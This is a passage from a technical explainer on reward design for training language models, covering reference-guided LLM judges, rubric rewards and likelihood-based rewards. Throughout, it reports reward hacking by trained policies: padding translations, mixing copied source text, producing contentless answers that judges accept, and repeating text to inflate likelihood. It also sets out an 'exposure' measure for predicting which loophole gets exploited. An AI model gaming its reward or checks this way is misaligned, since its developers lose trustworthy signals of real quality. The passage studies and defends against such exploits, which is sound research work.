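With only the language check added, XCOMET reached its highest value, but BLEU was lower than before training because the model padded its translations (the references averaged 62 tokens). A developer who relied on XCOMET would have stopped there and missed the padding. BLEU here is computed on pieces of words, for translation out of seven languages, and XCOMET gives a translation in the wrong language the worst possible score.

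The word-alignment check created a new loophole. Words copied from the source align perfectly with themselves, so the model could raise its score by mixing two languages, and the language detector often missed this. Liu and colleagues had to add a second detector to find and remove the copied parts before scoring. The weight also needed tuning, since raising it from 20 to 25 lowered average BLEU on the development data from 19.7 to 16.7.

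With all these repairs in place, Liu and colleagues asked people to compare translations from before and after training. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, people preferred the trained model's translation 42% of the time and the original model's 24% of the time, and the rest were ties. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

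## Does a language-model judge that reads the reference do better?

An LLM judge that uses a reference receives the prompt, the reference and the answer in a single input. Depending on its instructions, it decides whether the answer agrees with the reference, rates the answer from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two answers. Yes-or-no judgments suit questions with a short correct answer, such as a number or a name, while ratings and comparisons suit advice, summaries and stories.

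BLEU and COMET measure how similar two texts are, but we can tell a judge which differences matter. A competent judge will accept "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen" when the reference is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", and reject "do take ibuprofen with warfarin" although only one word is missing. It can also rate an answer above the reference, which a similarity metric cannot do.

The reference supplies facts that the judge may not know. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that a model that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once it had the reference. When no reference exists, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this makes judges much better at spotting wrong answers when they know the right one. But a judge that is confident in a wrong answer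 will mark correct answers as wrong.

### The judge needs instructions

How much a reference helps depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as judges. The judges picked the better answer in 1,385 pairs from five datasets, where people had already picked the one they thought better. GPT-4o wrote the references, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table includes prompts from two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF.

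| Prompt | Source of the reference | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | none | 72.3% |
| LLMBar | the judge itself | 73.3% |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| HREF | none | 72.5% |
| HREF | GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | none | 73.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, "which is more similar?" | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, "which is better?" | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Adding a reference to the older prompts gained only about 2 points. The best prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to compare how closely each answer matches its quality, and it gained 5.4 points over the same team's prompt without a reference. (The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points uses the weaker LLMBar prompt as the baseline.)

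The best prompt also tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That could repeat a fault of the overlap metrics, which give the warfarin advice a lower score for adding "but ask your pharmacist".

The gains were largest on HREF (7.3 points) and on a set of pairs built to mislead judges (7.1 points). In that set, the worse answer doesn't follow the instructions but has an attractive feature, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. The judge can check such an answer against the reference.

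Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. The paper's appendix says that every judge improved significantly, but Qwen2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4% in the paper's own figures. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, the best prompt raised its accuracy only from 86.8% to 87.6%. Asking it only which answer was more similar to the reference lowered its accuracy to 84.6%, so a strong judge apparently does worse when it compares similarity instead of making its own assessment.

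To help, a reference also has to be better than what the judge could work out alone. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. When an expert rewrote 23 references for the misleading pairs, the accuracy of four strong judges on that set rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points. GPT-4o's gain is weak evidence, and the other three judges provide a fairer test, because the researchers had chosen cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its score could hardly fall.

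Extra references improved the judge's accuracy only slightly. Taking a majority vote over three judgments, each with a reference from a different model, raised it from 81.4% to 82.2%, and using five references raised it to 82.3%. Overlap metrics gain much more from extra references.

The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had references, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Some of that increase must come from better judgments, but judges that read the same flawed reference could also agree because they make the same mistake.

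### Training on the judge's verdicts

Shi and colleagues then tested whether better judging leads to better training. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than the two being trained, wrote references for 60,000 prompts at a total cost of about $40. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on these references with SFT. Each model then wrote five answers to every prompt and judged its own answers, comparing all ten pairs with the reference in view. Finally, the researchers trained each model with DPO, using its answer with the best average result for each prompt as the chosen answer and the one with the worst as the rejected answer.

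For comparison, the researchers repeated the DPO stage with other ways of ranking the five answers, including ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data. The scores come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
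| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no SFT on references | 49.2 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with judge and reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
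| SFT, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The judge with a reference beat ROUGE and BERTScore in every column and did about as well as ArmoRM, without needing preference data to train a separate reward model. But a judge without a reference achieved most of the same gain over SFT. Averaged over the four columns, it scored 14.2 points higher than SFT, and the reference added another 4.4. The gap of 2.3 points in the last column is within the margin of error.

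ROUGE also did better than earlier results would suggest. It raised both Arena-Hard scores by about 10 points over SFT, and for Llama it came within 2 points of the judge without a reference. Here ROUGE only ranked five answers from a model already trained on good references, so the policy had little chance to drift toward odd text.

Language models graded all of these results, so the judge-trained models may have benefited from biases shared by the training judge and the final one. A human evaluation would show how much of their lead over ROUGE is real.

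The choice of reference writer mattered more than the choice of judge on AlpacaEval but hardly mattered on Arena-Hard. With references from GPT-4o-mini, Llama's final score fell from 73.1 to 44.4 on AlpacaEval but only from 58.7 to 58.3 on Arena-Hard. Much of the AlpacaEval loss had appeared after SFT, when Llama scored 28.7 instead of 53.9. Reading the reference helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, where an answer is often either right or wrong. Qwen gained less on creative tasks.

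### Turning the reference into a checklist

A judge that gives one overall score has to weigh accuracy, safety, completeness and tone all at once. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model read each prompt and its reference and write a list of criteria that a judge can check separately. Researchers call such a list a rubric. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

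$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference calculates the total deficit as $40 \times 65 \times 0.3 = 780$ milliequivalents, but recommends giving only about 150 because correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. Two are essential and count 1.0 each: using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three are important and count 0.7 each: explaining why the correction is only partial, showing the calculation and using the patient's data. Commenting on the severity of the deficit is optional and counts 0.3. Avoiding the listed pitfall of not mentioning the risk of overcorrection counts 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3.

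Suppose an answer uses the patient's data, works through the formula and then recommends all 780 units. If the judge credits the working, the answer scores $(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7)/5.3 \approx 0.45$. An answer that gives the safe dose and explains the danger but leaves out the calculation scores $(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 \approx 0.49$. Getting the dose wrong loses no more points than missing any other essential item, so it can have little effect on a weighted sum, much as a missing "not" has little effect on unigram F1.

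Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which allows one fatal error to outweigh several small merits. This worked better overall than the fixed sum. They used this score to train Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the model on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

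| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge that compares the answer with the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

The same expert answers helped much more when used for grading than when used as text to imitate. Letting the judge see the reference added 7.8 points, and converting the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the same kind of rubric scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. A stronger rubric writer could partly make up for not having the reference. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one reached 34.2%.

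HealthBench grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the test, so the comparison favors rubric training. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides more independent evidence. On those questions, rubric training beat the judge without a reference by up to 7% in relative terms.

In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesizes its own reference when none exists, and the version of the model from before training turns that reference into yes-or-no criteria. This extends rubrics to prompts that nobody has answered, but a false statement in the synthesized reference could become a criterion that every answer has to meet.

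Even an accurate judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of flawed rewards, describes a study that trained models on rubrics. During medical training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented that growth, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

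### When the judge overrules the reference

A reference can only supply missing knowledge if the judge accepts it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference, so an answer that repeated the wrong reference counted as correct. Some replacements were unrelated answers of the same general type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes. The table shows five of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, where guessing would give 50%.

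| Judge | Original reference | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

Most of the errors came from rejecting answers that matched the replaced reference. When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that agreed with the judge's own mistaken belief, accuracy hardly changed. So the judges could follow the instructions, but they gave their existing beliefs priority over the reference. Larger models weren't consistently better, and detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step all failed to solve the problem. Accuracy dropped most on SciQ. On PopQA, where most questions are about people, a plausible replacement barely affected several judges.

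An unrelated replacement is often absurd, so the middle column exaggerates how often this would happen with ordinary references. The plausible replacements are closer to the case that matters in training, in which a specialist's reference contradicts a common belief. If the judge rejects answers that repeat the specialist's fact, GRPO makes the policy less likely to state it. Rejecting answers that match the reference could also protect the policy when the reference is wrong. A developer who wants that protection without losing the specialist's facts needs a judge that can identify the more reliable source, and agreement with the reference doesn't measure that ability.

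### A reference delays reward hacking

Scoring an answer by whether it beats a reference, instead of on its own, can delay reward hacking. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotionally supportive conversation. In one experiment they used WorldPM, an ordinary reward model, to provide the reward. When they used its score directly, hacking began after about 3,000 samples, and the answers quickly became much longer. Hacking began after about 4,000 samples when they instead used the probability that the answer was better than a fixed reference.

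The Bradley–Terry model may explain why the reference delayed the problem without ending it. In this model, the probability that an answer beats the reference depends only on the difference between their scores. All answers to a prompt are compared with the same reference, so subtracting its score can't change their order, and a reward model that overrates long answers still ranks the longest one first. The subtraction does change the size of the rewards. An answer that leads the reference by 1 point gets 0.73, one that leads by 4 gets 0.98, and one that leads by 7 gets 0.999, so padding an answer that is already far ahead adds almost nothing to its reward. GRPO partly undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation, because tiny differences become large again if every answer in the group is far ahead.

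Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise, which delayed hacking too. Under that rule, all winning answers get the same reward, regardless of length.

For the final model, they replaced WorldPM with an LLM judge that they had trained to reason before comparing an answer with the reference. The reward then rose steadily, without the sudden jump in length. WorldPM had been more accurate than the LLM judge on the test comparisons, though, at 98.0% against 93.3%. The runs also differed in other ways. The one with the LLM judge had a second reward for sounding human, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

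Other LLM judges have also failed when policies were trained against them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with ordinary judges earned rising reward while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Rubrics didn't prevent this. Judges that reason first are harder to fool, but Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against them learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge as well.

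### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

A judge that reads the reference can still accept answers that contain nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a program that compared final answers with the reference rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

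If such errors were random, they would matter less than one might expect. A correct answer would earn an average reward of $1 - 0.162 = 0.838$ and a wrong one 0.336. In general, with false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In this case $J$ is about 0.50. The signal is half as strong as it would be with a perfect judge, but it still points the right way. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. (A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't universal.)

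An error that the policy can trigger is far more damaging than a random one, because the policy can trigger it every time and training keeps reinforcing the behavior that does so. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the reward accepted any answer with a certain easily produced feature, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

The false-positive rate measures how often a trick works but not how often a policy will try it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

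$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the fraction of the policy's answers that show a given pattern before training, FPR is how often the judge accepts that pattern as correct, and $N$ is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their experiments. Suppose 4% of answers show pattern A, which the judge accepts 30% of the time, and 0.3% show pattern B, which it accepts 90% of the time. The judge then rewards A about 3.1 times per step and B only about 0.7 times. A test of the judge alone would identify B as the bigger problem, but the policy is rewarded for A more than four times as often.

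Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, each of which compared the policy's answer with the reference. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the task was mathematics with whole-number answers. The researchers tracked 14 known kinds of contentless answer. The untrained policy almost never produced them (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on small amounts of each. In every run seeded this way, each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers rotated these shares so that a kind's frequency didn't depend on how often judges accepted it.

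The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2. Within the 300 steps of training, the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

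All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

At the start of training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. When the policy can't solve a problem, an answer with no content may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and it then gets most of the update. On easy problems, correct answers earn rewards too, so the same answer gets less of the update. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

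A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation. In one pair of judges, the original was 93.3% accurate, and a version its developers had fine-tuned for checking answers was 97.9% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge made fewer mistakes on the policy's ordinary answers, but it accepted two of the contentless patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. In Echo-N1, too, the reward model with the higher test accuracy was easier to hack.

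Lyu and colleagues recorded some predictions before training. In six further runs, they fine-tuned the policy on only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two ingredients gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in all six. In another four runs, they patched one pattern with a fixed rule, and the prediction from exposure was correct in three. The failed prediction was about a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall. Producing that pattern was barely more rewarding than answering normally, so the policy had little to learn.

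The evidence comes from one small policy and one kind of task, and the researchers planted the patterns. A larger model may find exploits that nobody has listed. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate took over later, once the first had become so common that it no longer stood out within its group.

### Auditing a reward before training

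A developer who wants to use this result has to test the judge and the policy together. The developer samples answers from the policy on the actual training prompts, groups the wrong ones that the judge accepts, and multiplies each group's frequency by the judge's acceptance rate for it. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of what a training run generates. A pattern that the judge always accepts reaches an exposure of 1.92 when it makes up 0.75% of answers, which would be about 30 answers in a sample of that size.

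The audit should concentrate on hard prompts and guide which flaws to fix. In two of the patched runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one as before the patch. When they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with another pattern. Fixing one flaw at a time therefore helps little unless the developer recalculates the exposure of the remaining flaws.

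Training also changes how often the policy produces each pattern, so an audit goes out of date. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy score alongside the reward. For mathematics, a program that checks the final answer can provide that score. For medical advice or conversation, people would have to score at least a sample of the answers.

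Longer runs need a more thorough search for exploits. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 answers and always succeeds has an exposure of 0.26 in Lyu and colleagues' setup, too low to matter in 300 steps. If their timing relation also holds for rarer patterns, which nobody has tested, this exploit would take hold after about seven times as many steps as a pattern with an exposure of 1.92. A sample of 4,000 answers would contain only about four examples of it.

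## What if the reward is the model's own probability of the reference?

An LLM judge adds a second model to the training run, and a policy can learn to fool it. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use the policy itself to compute the reward instead. The policy reasons about a prompt and gives an answer. The training program then replaces that answer with the reference and computes the probability that the policy assigns to each of the reference's tokens. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable earns a higher reward. Scoring the reference takes a single pass through the network because it doesn't require generating any text.

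Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 6. The policy might give "6" a probability of 0.9 after sound reasoning but only 0.05 after a mistake. If these probabilities are the rewards, training makes the sound reasoning more likely.

### Three versions of the reward

Let $z$ be the reasoning, $T$ the number of tokens in the reference, and $p_t$ the probability of its token number $t$, given the prompt, the reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens. The three main versions are the probability of the whole reference, the mean token probability and the log-probability:

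$$R_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole reference as the reward. This is a less noisy form of exact matching. If the reference has a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning, VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3, whereas sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 for 30% of samples and 0 for the rest.

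They trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate model that checked the answers. But they kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and the reason is easy to see if every token has a probability of 0.8:

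| Length of the reference | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.33 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| 200 tokens | 4 in 10²⁰ | 0.8 | −44.6 |

Better reasoning might raise the probability of every token in the long reference to 0.9. The probability of the whole reference would still be below one in a billion, so the reward would hardly change. GRPO could magnify this small difference by dividing by the standard deviation, but VeriFree only subtracts an average. The log-probability would rise from −44.6 to −21.1. *GeneralThinker* is one of the later methods that use the log-probability, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes it as more practical for long references.

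Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) introduced the mean token probability in *RLPR*. They point out that one improbable token, such as an unexpected synonym, can dominate a product. For example, token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.006 and a mean of 0.54. Raising the 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only to 0.55. When they removed the averaging from their method, its score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

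### Why part of the update is SFT

A BLEU score for a given answer stays the same when the policy's weights change, but the probability of the reference doesn't. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R\big]$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the policy gradient applied to the reasoning. If the reward is the log-probability of the reference, the other term is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, which is the SFT gradient with the model's reasoning added to the prompt. It trains the policy to write the reference after whatever reasoning came before.

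Zhou and colleagues warn that the SFT term could teach the model to give answers that contradict its reasoning. In their example, the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6, but the SFT term still trains the model to answer "6". VeriFree multiplies the SFT term by the probability of the reference, so the term has little effect when the reasoning leads to a different answer. They say this is why VeriFree did better than earlier log-probability methods, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

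RLPR has no SFT term. It treats the reward as a fixed number and reinforces the whole response, including the model's own answer, although the reward depends only on the reasoning.

### Short answers and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards on four datasets, using two 3-billion-parameter models already trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers that a program can check. Alpaca (general instructions and responses) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) each have about 50,000 long answers.

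These are the results for Llama on MATH. The model answered either by greedy decoding ("greedy") or by drawing tokens according to their probabilities ("sampled"). Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per reference token, so lower is better and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Correct, greedy | Correct, sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
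| SFT on the answers, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

With greedy decoding, all the rewards worked about equally well. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report 38.3% with exact matching and 37.9% with log-probability, a difference well within the variation between runs, although they write that every probability-based reward beat exact matching.

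The differences in the other columns come from how each reward treats unlikely answers. Raising the reference's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to the probability reward but 2.3 to the log-probability reward. A model trained on log-probability therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. The model is then less likely to be confidently wrong, but its sampled answers are wrong more often.

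On long answers, the rewards behaved very differently. This table shows the results for Llama. The reasoning lengths include about five formatting tokens.

| Training | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, reasoning length | Alpaca, perplexity | Alpaca, reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
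| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The probability reward failed, as expected from the arithmetic. Log-probability matched SFT, but the model had almost stopped reasoning, so the method had effectively become SFT. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. But mean token probability came very close on long answers, so its main disadvantage is somewhat worse perplexity on short ones.

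Perplexity is also a narrow test of a long answer. It measures how well the model predicts the reference, which both SFT and log-probability training optimize. Nobody rated the answers the trained models wrote.

The reasoning disappeared because training favored shorter passages. Before training, the references were more probable directly after the question than after a passage of the model's own reasoning, and among passages for the same question, shorter ones tended to give the reference a higher log-probability. On the mathematics problems with short answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered, presumably because the model needed it to find the answer.

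Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to preserve the reasoning with a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. Both penalties kept the reasoning longer but made the reference less probable. They also tried using SFT first to get the model used to reasoning before it answers. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched SFT. In an earlier study, a related log-probability method called JEPO did eventually beat SFT on long answers, after training for roughly ten times as long. Reasoning may therefore help, but only after much longer training. Or a model may gain little from reasoning beforehand because it can do much of its thinking internally while it writes a long answer.

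### Does a higher probability mean a better answer?

Yu and colleagues tested whether the mean token probability separates right answers from wrong ones. They sampled eight responses per prompt, had people mark each correct or incorrect, and kept 50 prompts from a mathematics dataset and 50 from a general one. They measured the separation with ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

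On the general questions, the mean token probability scored about 0.90, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 0.69 for a model trained to check answers and 0.61 for a program that compares answers by fixed rules. The program scored low because it rejected many correct answers. A program that never accepted a wrong answer would score 0.61 if it recognized only 22% of the right ones. The fixed-rule program scored 0.95 on mathematics. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave better scores than the trained checker on both datasets. This is good evidence for short answers, but it covers only 100 prompts, and the responses came from a model that hadn't been trained on this reward.

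Some references are probable without any reasoning. If the policy already gives "No" a probability of 0.6, reasoning that leaves it at 0.6 has contributed nothing. RLPR therefore subtracts the score that the reference gets without reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the responses in a group, but the floor at zero gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less probable. In principle, the floor could also reduce the pressure to stop reasoning on long answers, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues' version of the mean reward doesn't include it.

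Training with RLPR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven reasoning tests from 40.9 to 53.6. A rule-based reward reached 52.6 and VeriFree 49.4. VeriFree's lower score conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that it matches or beats a separate checker. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves on a different model and found it sensitive to the wording of the training prompt, which may explain part of the gap.

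### Giving credit for a paraphrase

If the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference is "No", a policy might be more likely to answer "Quantum physics is not deterministic". The single word "No" could then have a low probability even after good reasoning. Huang and colleagues responded to this problem with their bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, instead score the model's answer by how probable the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to that answer.

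For each prompt, the policy writes several passages of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_M$, and the reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted average over them:

$$R(y, y^*) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)\, \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

A passage counts for more if it makes $y$ probable. Here is an invented example with three passages, showing the probability of each answer after each one:

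| Reasoning | "No" | "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Passage 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Passage 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Reward for the answer | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The paraphrase earns almost as much as the reference because the same reasoning leads to both. Exact matching would give it nothing.

The same logic can reward a mistake. In an example from Xiao and colleagues' training run, the correct answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, and the wrong answer, 13, received 0.313. They attribute this to 13 being close to 14. Plausibly, similar reasoning leads to both answers, with a slip in the final count. Partial credit may help a model that is still learning, but it would be less welcome for drug doses.

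Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. These are the averages over six tests:

| Reward | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Fixed rules | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Separate checking model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7 | 52.3 |

The gain over a separate checker is small. With 16 passages per question, training took 67 hours instead of 58. None of the tests measures paraphrasing directly, because four use mathematics problems and two are multiple-choice. The formula still contains the probability of the whole reference, so it should fail on long answers for the same reason as VeriFree.

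### Rewarding the model's own text

A reward can use the probability of the model's own response instead of a reference, and the difference matters a great deal. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The models learned to satisfy the constraint and neglect the request, so the researchers added a bonus for responses to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned high probability given the request alone.

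| Qwen3 1.7B | Before training | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | 3.98 | 1.91 |
| Length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of distinct two-token sequences | 71% | 18% |

The model had learned to raise its likelihood by repeating itself, like the BARTScore-trained model that wrote "Mallorca!" over and over. The bonus was worth at most 0.1 points, compared with 1 for satisfying all the constraints, but it was enough to cause this likelihood inflation.

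Yoon and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the bonus only when a response's likelihood fell within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's response to the request with its constraints, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its response without them. A response above the upper limit earns nothing. Quality then stayed at 4.01, and the share of prompts on which the model met the constraints rose from 22% to 29%.

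### What remains of word overlap

When the reward is the probability of the reference, the policy can't raise its reward by repeating a phrase in its answer, because the reward doesn't depend on that answer. Adding the stray words that raised ROUGE scores doesn't help either, for the same reason. There is also no separate judge to accept an empty answer. The score takes context into account because the probability of each reference word depends on the reasoning and on the words before it.

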